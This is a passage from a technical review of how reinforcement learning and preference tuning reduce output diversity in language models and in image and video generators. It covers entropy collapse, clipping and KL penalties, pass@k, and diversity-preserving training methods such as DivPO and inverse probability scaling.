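For example, suppose a model continues a solution with X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time. X leads to a correct answer in 70% of cases and Y in 20%, so the average success rate is 60% and the advantages are 0.1 and −0.4. The score for X rises by 0.08η and the score for Y falls by the same amount. With η = 1, the formula gives an entropy drop of 0.035, close to the exact 0.036. If the two success rates were swapped, Y would gain and entropy would rise until Y became as likely as X.

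The proof assumes that training can adjust each score separately, but in a real network all the scores depend on shared parameters. Cui and colleagues therefore checked the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as a single choice. The covariance and the drop in entropy changed in similar ways during training, and both were largest early on. The covariance stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was also higher on easy problems, where the model's high-probability answers were more often right.

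Part of the early drop in entropy is what training should produce, because the model is assigning more probability to steps that work. The drop does harm when probability concentrates on those steps before the model has sampled a rarer step that works better.

### Loosening the clip

GRPO and the older algorithm PPO limit how much one batch of answers can change the model. They divide each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. Cui and colleagues set ε to 0.2. At that setting, a token with a positive advantage that starts at 1% can rise to only about 1.2% before the limit applies. A token that starts at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%, so the upper limit mostly restrains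 rare tokens.

Clip-higher, a technique from the training system DAPO, raises only the upper limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, typically to 1.28. This lets the probability of rare but successful tokens rise more with each batch. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a further reason to expect clip-higher to work, by proving in a simplified setting with random rewards that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it. Some of the entropy loss in real training may therefore come from the clipping rule rather than from what the model has learned about good answers.

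### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

An entropy bonus adds α × entropy to the quantity that training maximizes. Cui and colleagues found the bonus hard to tune. It had little effect when α was 0.001 or less, and entropy exploded when α was 0.01. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other methods.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped bonus to a token's advantage when the model's entropy was high at that point, but treats the bonus as a constant when computing the update. Training then reinforces choices made at uncertain points without directly pushing entropy up. The paper found high entropy at words that connect reasoning steps, such as "because" and "however", which may be where a solution changes direction.

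In Cui and colleagues' tests, a KL penalty kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy. This result might depend on how they implemented the penalty. Software estimates the divergence from samples because it can't compute the exact value over every possible answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that an accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong update.

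The simplest estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model is the logarithm of the ratio between each token's new probability and its reference probability. Putting this estimate in the loss has zero average effect on the update, so it adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, training became unstable at two of the four penalty weights they tried. Training was stable when they subtracted the estimate from the reward instead, which gives the correct update. GRPO puts a different estimate in the loss. According to Shah and colleagues' formula for its gradient, its average effect on each token is that of a forward KL penalty, although the stated objective uses reverse KL. An experiment in which a KL penalty fails may therefore not have applied the intended penalty.

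### Restraining a few tokens

A tiny share of tokens accounts for much of the pressure on entropy. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues designed two methods that restrain only such tokens. Both calculate a value for each token in a batch:

c = (log probability − batch average) × (advantage − batch average)

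Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with c between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov selects the tokens with the highest c (0.2% of the batch for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model) and penalizes changes from the probabilities they had when the model wrote the answers.

The table shows accuracy after training Qwen2.5 models on math. The averages are plain means of the paper's seven test scores. AIME is an American high-school competition with 30 problems a year.

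| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% | 16.2% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 39.8% | 46.5% | 22.3% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% | 22.7% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.8% |

The averages printed in the paper differ from these by up to 1.3 points and put KL-Cov ahead of Clip-Cov on the smaller model. Both methods beat ordinary GRPO on either set of averages, and by more on the larger model. KL-Cov's gain on AIME 2025 is between four and five problems. Clip-Cov scored below ordinary GRPO on one competition set, AMC, at both sizes, although Cui and colleagues claim improvements on every benchmark. Clip-higher helped early in training and then became unstable. On the larger model, it lowered accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 from 84.2% to 77.2%.

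### When higher entropy doesn't help

Cui and colleagues could raise or lower entropy by adjusting their methods, but they found no relationship between the level they chose and accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, reports a similar problem. It recommends Clip-Cov, but a run without Clip-Cov maintained its entropy while accuracy rose and fell. In another run, Clip-Cov gave an early gain, but then the model's answers became much shorter.

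Deliberately reducing entropy can even raise accuracy. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary RLVR with training that rewards a model only for being more certain, without checking its answers. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Trained to reduce entropy | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.2% | 43.9% |
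| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 27.7% | 31.5% |

For the two Qwen models, greater certainty alone produced about four-fifths of the gain from ordinary RLVR, but it didn't help the Llama model. These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Ye and colleagues used the best checkpoint for methods whose accuracy collapsed later in training. Still, they show that a model whose most likely answers are often right can improve by giving them more often. Greater certainty has another drawback. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with a more severe entropy collapse were more poorly calibrated.

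### Whether base models can solve more problems

All these accuracy figures are based on single answers, so they can't show whether a model has lost the ability to solve some problems. Researchers look for such losses by measuring pass@k over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RLVR, it solves A in 90% and never solves B. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

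*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) beat their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. This held across math, code and problems with images. On the math benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell steadily.

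To check whether lucky guesses explain a base model's success at large k, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing explains little of the GSM8K result. Results on code are stronger evidence against guessing, because a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

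Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, though this result might also depend on the implementation.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue, on weaker evidence, that the base model sets an upper bound on what RLVR can achieve. They found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked only two problems. Pass@k also can't distinguish an ability the model lacks from one it rarely uses. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@256 is 92%. At 0.1%, it is only 23%, but 5,000 attempts would almost certainly include a correct one. Training that raises a success rate from one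 in a million to one in a hundred gives users a practically new ability, even if the base model could in theory have found the solution.

Other researchers argue that the training methods are at fault. *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, describes much longer training on a wide mix of tasks, with a KL penalty and occasional resets of the reference model. It reports that the trained model solved some problems that its starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order, or curriculum, can also take a model beyond its base. These claims don't contradict Yue and colleagues' measurements, which cover particular training runs. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RLVR could eventually overtake the base model. They also found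 that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the solutions of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, beat its base at every k. A model of that size can therefore learn to solve more problems, and the obstacle is more likely to be finding the solutions.

To settle the dispute, researchers could train copies of one base model with short, long and curriculum-based RLVR and test them on new problems whose answers are hard to guess. They would need thousands of attempts per problem, with the best prompt and temperature for each model. If longer training repeatedly raised success rates from near zero to substantial levels, the base model would not be a practical limit. The researchers would also have to rule out simpler explanations for the gains, such as the model learning the answer format of an unfamiliar puzzle.

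### Rewarding pass@k

Developers can also make pass@k the training target. They draw k answers and reward the whole group if any of them is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the quantity to maximize is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k at 8, a small increase in p counts 3.8 times as much as in ordinary training when p is 10%, but only 0.06 times as much when p is 50%. The objective therefore shifts effort to problems that the model rarely solves.

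Pass@k training also rewards a model for keeping more than one method. Suppose method X solves 60% of problems, method Y solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which one a problem needs. Under ordinary RLVR, the model earns the most reward by always choosing X, which gives 60% accuracy however many attempts it makes. When the reward is pass@2, the best strategy is to choose X 60% of the time and Y 40%. This raises pass@2 to 76% but lowers accuracy on a single attempt to 52%. The change helps when a test can pick out the correct attempt, as with code, but not when a user sees only one answer.

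## Preference-tuned image and video generators

Image generators also lose variety when developers tune them to human preferences. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. The generator produces a narrow range of high-scoring images, with nearly identical faces or the same overexposed lighting. The note *Generative AI mode collapse* connects the problem to "the Midjourney look", the recognizable style of one commercial product, but it includes no measurements, and the style could also come from the product's training images or sampling settings. Tests of open models before and after tuning provide better evidence.

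### From noise to a tuned image

A diffusion model generates an image from a text prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Flow models are closely related. In a common version, developers mix a real image with noise, as (1 − t) × image + t × noise, and train a network to predict the difference between the noise and the image. To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise at t = 1 and uses the network's predictions to move step by step to t = 0. With the usual sampling method for flow models, the prompt and the starting noise determine the result.

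Developers can tune an image or video generator with a reward model of human taste, such as PickScore or HPSv2, which scores a finished image for a prompt. DDPO treats each denoising step as an action and makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. Flow-GRPO applies GRPO to flow models and adds a little noise at every sampling step during training so that sampling can follow different paths. Diffusion-DPO needs no reward model. It adds noise to a preferred and a rejected image, then trains the network to improve on a reference model's predictions more for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

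### What tuned generators lose

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, tuned two open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts. They used DreamSim, a similarity model trained on human judgments, to measure the distance between images for the same prompt, and also computed the Vendi score, the effective number of different images. The table shows results for models tuned with PickScore. The last four rows show methods meant to preserve diversity.

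| Model | SD 1.5, DreamSim | SD 1.5, Vendi | SD 3.5, DreamSim | SD 3.5, Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.748 | 79.0 | 0.647 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 36.9 | 0.376 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.415 | 43.7 | 0.401 | 39.1 |
| GARDO | 0.457 | 42.1 | 0.444 | 43.1 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 41.4 | 0.440 | 42.6 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 44.9 | 0.469 | 44.0 |

GRPO reduced the DreamSim distance by 49% on the older model and 42% on the newer one. DDPO, tested only on the older model, caused a similar loss. The Vendi scores also halved, but they don't measure variety within a single prompt. A set of 40 images can't have a Vendi score above 40, so the scores must cover images pooled from several prompts.

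Recall, another of their measures, estimates how much of the original model's range the tuned model still covers. It fell from 100% to 20% on the older model and to 7% on the newer one. These figures overstate the loss of variety, because recall also drops when a model's style changes. For example, the sampling method CADS made the older model's images more varied than usual by DreamSim distance, yet recall was only 66%. Some of the lost variety may also have been among bad images, which none of these measures excludes.

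Chen and colleagues used DivGenBench, a benchmark of 3,200 prompts, to measure separate kinds of variety. They tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model, with the reward model HPS-v2.1 and two methods based on GRPO.

| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | After DanceGRPO | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Coverage of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
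| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Variety of saturation, brightness and contrast | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

Only the layout test compares images made from the same prompt. The other prompts ask for different facial features, painting styles or lighting, so a low score on those prompts means the model isn't following the request. In the terms used for language models, these generators lost steerability as well as variety in their default output. Twenty evaluators looked at sets of images from five models and picked the model that best delivered the requested variety. For lighting and color, they picked the original FLUX 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7%.

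The reward model causes part of the loss of diversity. Chen and colleagues found that HPS-v2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy images, even when the prompt specifies minimalism. Flow-GRPO raised the average HPS-v2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367, while the score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt describes, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes similar biases toward particular compositions and color schemes. Typicality bias in text begins with the raters' own preferences, but Chen and colleagues argue that people would not rate the glossy images as highly as the reward model does.

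### Different noise, similar images

Correcting these biases wouldn't remove the pressure toward a single kind of image. As with text, the reward model scores each image separately, and the optimum under a KL penalty has the same exponential form. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe a generator as a mixture of visual types. If a type has a share w of the images, its share changes at the rate

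w × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

Types with above-average rewards become more common, while the others decline. The researchers conclude that only the best type survives, but types that tie for the highest reward would all survive.

Collapse works differently in a flow model than in a language model. A language model draws tokens at random, and its collapse often shows in their probabilities. In a flow model, all the randomness can come from the starting noise, which is just as random after tuning as before. Collapse happens when the model turns different noise into similar images. An ideal flow never turns two different noise samples into exactly the same image, but the differences may be too small for a viewer to care about. Researchers therefore have to look for collapse in the finished images.

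The timing of the loss is also specific to these models, because their diversity depends mostly on the early denoising steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues generated sets of images that shared their early steps and differed only in the later ones. The more steps the images shared, the more alike they were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. Composition takes shape in these early steps, while later ones mostly refine details. The standard KL penalty is weakest in the early steps, where it is most needed, because its formula divides by the variance of the noise added at each step, which is largest at the start.

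### Guidance, filtering and distillation

Image generators can lose variety without any preference tuning. The most common cause is classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that makes images follow the prompt more closely. At every step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software combines them:

λ × prediction with prompt + (1 − λ) × prediction without prompt

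When λ is 1, the software uses only the prediction made with the prompt. Raising λ to 7.5 multiplies that prediction by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction made without the prompt, which exaggerates the prompt's effect.

In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) varied this setting and others on several generators. They measured consistency by having a second model answer questions about whether each image matched its prompt. They measured realism and diversity by comparing the generated images with real photographs and with one another. More guidance usually improved consistency and realism but reduced diversity. Consistency improved most when λ was raised from 1.01 to 3, and realism usually stopped improving above 7.5.

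Filtering also reduced diversity, though less than guidance did. In filtering, the software generates several images and keeps those that best match the prompt according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. This resembles best-of-N sampling in language models. Both guidance and filtering leave the model's weights unchanged, so users can recover the lost variety by changing the settings.

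Distillation, which trains a model to produce images in fewer steps, changes the model's weights. Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL, produced considerably less varied images for the same prompt than the original, with similar or slightly lower realism. Astolfi and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to distilling the model with adversarial training, as in GANs.

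Newer generators in Astolfi and colleagues' study were generally more consistent or realistic but less varied. On prompts for everyday objects in six world regions, the oldest model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, often offered the best combinations of scores. The researchers warn that maximizing realism may strengthen stereotypes about how a place looks. They didn't compare models before and after preference tuning, so the trend isn't evidence about its effects. Given this trend, though, an auditor can't attribute a finished product's narrow style to preference tuning without ruling out guidance and distillation.

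### Remedies for image generators

In experiments by Liu, Li and colleagues, a KL penalty recovered only about a tenth of the DreamSim distance that GRPO had removed.

**Combining reward models** can reduce the loss of diversity because an image then has to satisfy more than one set of preferences. When Chen and colleagues added a CLIP score to the HPS-v2.1 reward, the similarity between faces generated by the Flow-GRPO model fell from 0.391 to 0.276, slightly below that of the original FLUX. The model's coverage of artistic styles rose from 0.044 to 0.133, still below the original FLUX's 0.179.

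Chen and colleagues' own method, D²-Align, **corrects the reward**. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward model's score for a glossy image. They learned a shift in the reward model's numerical representation of the prompt that raises the scores of images from the untuned generator, rather than choosing such words by hand. They then tuned the generator with the shifted scores. The tuned generator's images were more varied than the original FLUX's on all four measures, and evaluators preferred them overall in 48.2% of choices among five models.

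Part of this advantage may come from shorter training. D²-Align tuned the generator for 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. SRPO, which used 20 steps without the correction, also beat the original FLUX on three of the four diversity measures. Step counts aren't directly comparable across methods, so a fair test would compare their diversity scores at the same level of reward.

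DiverseGRPO **rewards unusual images**. It groups the images for a prompt by visual similarity and gives each one a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of its group. With 16 images, this factor is 2 for an image in a group of four and 4 for an image in a group by itself. DiverseGRPO also replaces the KL penalty with one that doesn't weaken in the early steps and doesn't apply in the later ones. It increased DreamSim diversity by 14% to 19% compared with Flow-GRPO, with slightly better quality scores. Liu, Huang and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the Flow-GRPO runs and didn't report the original models' diversity, so these percentages don't show how much of the loss the method prevented. In tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, DiverseGRPO recovered about a fifth of the lost DreamSim distance.

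**DRIFT**, a method from Liu, Li and colleagues, combines three changes. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a group of them that are close together, which removes outliers. It adds noise to the model's representation of the prompt during training, and it rewards images that differ from the rest of their group. At similar reward, DRIFT recovered about half of the lost DreamSim distance on the older model and a third on the newer one. But it uses DreamSim in training, which gives it an advantage on that measure. By Vendi score, it recovered only about a fifth of the loss on either model, and on the older one it barely beat an ordinary KL penalty.

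Liu, Li and colleagues also claim to prove that their diversity reward doesn't change which model is optimal, but their own formula contradicts this. Over the whole denoising process, the reward adds up to a multiple of the finished image's distance from the others, so an unusual image can earn a higher total than a common one with a slightly better PickScore. Changing the optimum is useful because training toward the original one pushes the model to collapse.

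*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes two narrower approaches. OSCAR adds noise during generation in directions that should change the image without lowering its quality. DisCo penalizes similar faces within a single picture of several people. Comparing whole images could miss this repetition.

### Less motion in video

There is less evidence on video, and most of it concerns movement within a clip, not variety among clips made from the same prompt. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag et al., 2025) found that raters often prefer slow-moving clips because current generators make more visible errors, such as distorted limbs, in clips with a lot of motion. DPO on these preferences then teaches the model to avoid motion, and in the paper's early experiments it substantially reduced movement in the model's videos.

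Automated rewards can have the same effect. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, made three reduced-motion versions of each edited video, two by holding frames for longer and one by freezing the clip. A combined reward for appearance and smoothness gave its highest score to one of these versions in 97% of cases. A frozen video scores very highly on consistency because its frames are identical.

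Two video reward models, VideoScore and VideoReward, chose a version with less motion in 80% and 76% of cases, respectively. Li and colleagues describe this as the same bias toward less motion, but random choice would give 75%, since three of the four candidates have less motion. The overall scores are therefore better evidence that the models barely respond to reduced motion than that they reward it. VideoReward's separate score for motion quality did show a strong bias, ranking a version with less motion highest in 98% of cases.

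People preferred the original video in 98% of votes against versions with suppressed or false motion. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding about raters, because holding frames makes a video jerky without removing its other flaws, whereas the slow clips in ordinary preference data often look cleaner. The raters in the earlier study probably chose slow clips because they had fewer errors, not because they moved less.

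Tuning with the combined reward reduced motion by 61% in one video editor, UniVideo. The same reward increased motion by 19% in a second model, CogVideoX-2b, though that test used only eight source videos. The effect therefore depends on the generator as well as the reward. Li and colleagues then trained a reward model that also takes the differences between successive frames as input. Tuning with it increased motion by only 1% in UniVideo and 9% in CogVideoX-2b.

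Wu and colleagues instead changed the preference data. They partly covered a real video with noise and had the model restore it twice, producing two clips with similar motion but different details. Raters could then compare quality without also choosing between more and less movement. This preserved motion, but the pairs were so alike that the tuned model had worse image quality and followed prompts less closely than one trained with ordinary DPO. The researchers largely fixed this by asking for a preference on each short segment. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip was better in at least one segment, which a single vote on the whole video would not have shown.

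## Training objectives that preserve diversity

Developers of language models, like those of image generators, can change the training itself. They can choose different preference pairs, alter the KL penalty or reward variety directly. Such a method is worth the effort only if it restores more variety than a higher temperature would, without making the answers worse.

### Choosing rare but good answers

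Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), introduced by Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps DPO's loss but changes the pairs of answers used for training. Developers often build DPO pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. DivPO instead uses the rarest high-scoring answer as the preferred one and the most common low-scoring answer as the rejected one.

One of the test prompts asked for five words that could appear in a story titled "The Eyes of the World". Suppose a model gives these five answers, invented here as an illustration:

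| Answer | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A: witness, global, vigilant, gaze, vision | 0.160 | High |
| B: prophecy, mirage, obsidian, exile, lantern | 0.150 | Low |
| C: travel, camera, news, culture, border | 0.130 | Medium |
| D: eyes, world, look, see, people | 0.115 | High |
| E: gravel, invoice, Tuesday, soup, elbow | 0.100 | Low |

A setting called ρ determines how close an answer must be to the top score to be eligible as the preferred answer, or to the bottom score to be eligible as the rejected one. The scores span 0.06, so a ρ of 30% allows a gap of 0.018, which means A and B can be preferred and D and E can be rejected. Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer A to E, while DivPO trains it to prefer B to D. One weakness is that this pair does not directly discourage E, which is both rare and bad.

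The researchers first tested DivPO on generating random personas, the task in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so often chose the name Astrid. Each model generated 10,000 personas at a temperature of 1. The table shows the number of distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. Offline training uses pairs generated by the starting model, while online training generates new pairs from the current model throughout training.

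| Model | Distinct values | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Offline DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Online training made DPO's collapse worse, because a model that repeats itself also generates repetitive training data, but it helped DivPO, which can stop favoring an answer once it is no longer rare. The DivPO abstract's claim of "45.6% more diverse" attributes is a percentage-point gap between the two online methods. DivPO's share of distinct values was more than six times online DPO's. But the test had no target distribution, and many real people share a name or an occupation, so a higher share of distinct values isn't necessarily more realistic.

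On the five-word task, DivPO with ρ at 30% produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO. Its average reward was 6.4% lower than DPO's but 39.6% higher than the original Llama model's. Some of the gain over Llama may come from following the format, because the researchers gave zero to any answer without exactly five words. They also used the same reward model to choose the training pairs and to judge the results.

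The advantage was smaller for full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model write a paragraph from each set of five words. With ρ at 10%, the stories scored slightly higher than those from Llama's own keywords but had fewer distinct words (737 compared with 766 per title). With ρ at 20%, they had more distinct words (784) but scored slightly lower. No setting improved on the original model in both score and number of distinct words.

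DivPO matched or outperformed the alternatives on the five-word task at every level of quality. The alternatives included the original Llama model at several temperatures and DPO with several values of β. The comparison didn't include the DPO model at higher temperatures, which a developer who has already run DPO could try without further training.

Other methods change how training treats competing good answers. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of DPO that treat two similarly good answers as a tie instead of picking an arbitrary winner. The paper's own method is for agents, which complete a task through a sequence of actions. The method compares different continuations from the same point and is meant to keep several that succeed.

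### Splitting the KL penalty

Soft Preference Learning, the method proposed in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty. The quantity to maximize becomes

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

where cross-entropy measures how improbable the model's answers are under the reference model. When α equals β, this is the ordinary RLHF objective. Raising α alone increases variety without tying the model more closely to the reference. The optimum is

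new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(β/α) × exp(reward ÷ α)

In the earlier example, two answers split raters 60–40 and are equally likely under the reference model. With α and β both at 0.1, the preferred answer gets 98% of the probability. Raising α to 0.2 reduces its share to 88%, and raising α to 1 reduces it to 60%, the same as among raters.

The paper calls α ÷ β a global temperature, because it flattens the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. A global temperature never changes how answers rank by probability, whereas token-level temperature can. The paper presents this as an important advantage, but preserving the ranking doesn't by itself prevent nonsense. Suppose two good answers have 49.5% each and 10,000 bad ones split the remaining 1% equally. At a global temperature of 2, the two good answers are still the most likely, but the bad ones together get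 about 88% of the probability.

The trained models didn't break down in this way, even at a global temperature of 11. This is probably because training stopped well short of the optimum and used pairs of ordinary answers, which put little direct pressure on the models to produce nonsense.

The main experiment compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The researchers plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine comparisons. It beat every sampling method in only six, because some of those methods cut off unlikely tokens and so work at higher temperatures. Quality still fell as the global temperature rose.

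A second experiment tested whether the added variety helps with math. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best, since varied attempts mainly help on problems that a model rarely solves. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the new method's best-of-128 accuracy was 10% higher than DPO's at a temperature of 1 and 4% higher than DPO's at a higher temperature. The new method needed 106 attempts to match the higher-temperature DPO model's accuracy with 128. Raising DPO's temperature, which requires no retraining, therefore closed more than half of the gap.

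Soft Preference Learning also improved calibration on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and TruthfulQA, with accuracy similar to DPO's. This is a weaker reason to retrain, since raising the temperature can often do the same on such tests.

### Other divergences

Replacing reverse KL with forward KL also keeps more probability on less preferred answers, but that includes bad answers. Suppose half of a reference model's answers are good, with a reward of 1, and half are bad, with a reward of 0. With β at 0.1, the optimum under reverse KL gives bad answers 0.005% of the probability, compared with 4.8% under forward KL.

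Experiments show a similar trade-off. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried several divergences with DPO and found that reverse KL gave the best accuracy but the least diversity, while forward KL gave the most diversity but lower accuracy. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* tested a family of divergences ranging from reverse to forward KL and found that going beyond forward KL produced incoherent text.

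### Rewarding diversity directly

Reinforcement learning can include a reward for being different from the other answers to the same prompt. If that is the only reward, a model can earn it with irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long text. *Forty Shades of Blue* therefore rewards diversity only in answers that meet a quality threshold set separately for each prompt. Answers below the threshold still receive a signal to improve their quality. Further penalties discourage excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors.

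*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) presents Darling (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), which combines a quality reward with a learned measure of how much responses differ in meaning. Unlike the entropy controls used for reasoning models, it doesn't reward mere rewording. On five benchmarks of instruction following and creative writing, the paper reports higher quality and more novelty than reinforcement learning on quality alone. It also reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k on competition math. If those results hold up, training for diversity doesn't always reduce quality, because a model that explores more during training can find better answers to reinforce.

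*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses tasks with several separate rewards, such as a program's speed and its readability. It trains a model to produce a set of solutions that covers different weightings of those rewards. This leaves out some useful compromises. Suppose three programs score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and readability. Whatever the weights, one of the first two has a weighted average of at least 5, while the third always averages 4. The third program therefore never ranks first, even though neither of the others beats it on both qualities.

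### Dividing the reward by frequency

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, removes the advantage that common answers have during reinforcement learning. It divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the current group. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains eight copies of correct answer A, two of correct answer B and six wrong ones. Ordinary training gives A a total reward of 8 and B a total of 2. With the scaling, each A earns 2 and each B earns 8, so both totals are 16.

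In the paper's simplified setting, the model learns to give each answer a probability proportional to its reward. This works well when wrong answers earn zero, but with graded scores, poor answers can get most of the probability. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand poor ones have 0.01 each, the poor answers together get 91% of the probability. Adding the same constant to every reward also changes the result, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning.

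Sinha and colleagues added the scaling to GRPO and trained Gemma-3 4B on three kinds of puzzle from the HypoSpace benchmark. Each puzzle has a known, finite set of valid solutions. The table shows the share of those solutions that the trained models found.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D block structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
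| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the causal-graph figure is the best of the 15 combinations of settings reported for that task. The worst, which used groups of only four answers, gave 17.6%. Larger groups give a better estimate of how common each answer is, but they let very rare answers receive enormous rewards. The method therefore caps the scaling, so it corrects the imbalance less completely.

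Inverse probability scaling also helped a small chemical model design molecules. On one task, the model found 7,371 distinct molecules above a quality threshold of 0.80, compared with 5,695 for the established method REINVENT. At a stricter threshold of 0.85, it found 1,580, compared with 418 for REINVENT. These counts exclude molecules that failed the threshold, so such molecules cannot account for the added variety.

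The method is harder to apply to stories or advice. If every answer in a group has different wording, each one has the same frequency, and the scaling changes nothing. A developer would first have to classify the answers by meaning, and the classifier's errors would affect the scaling. Sinha and colleagues tested the method only on tasks where software can identify matching outcomes.

### Changing supervised fine-tuning

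Preventing diversity loss during SFT requires changing SFT itself. The simplest change is to add an entropy bonus to the loss, but *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this bonus can dominate the loss for very unlikely tokens. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 50%, a sensible alternative 10%, and a nonsense token 0.0001%. Moving a tiny amount of probability from the most likely token to the nonsense token raises entropy about eight times as much as moving it to the sensible alternative.

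The paper's alternative, GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization), better balances the entropy term with imitation of the examples. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes GEM as a controlled transfer of probability from other tokens to the one in the training example. Ordinary SFT doesn't limit this transfer, so with a small dataset it can keep taking probability from plausible alternatives. GEM makes fewer, more targeted changes, which should preserve more of what the base model learned.

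### Setting the share of each perspective

A developer may care less about the total amount of variety than about how often a model expresses each view. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer specifies those shares in advance. Training then maximizes reward while keeping the model's answers close to the specified mix. In a simplified form, the objective is

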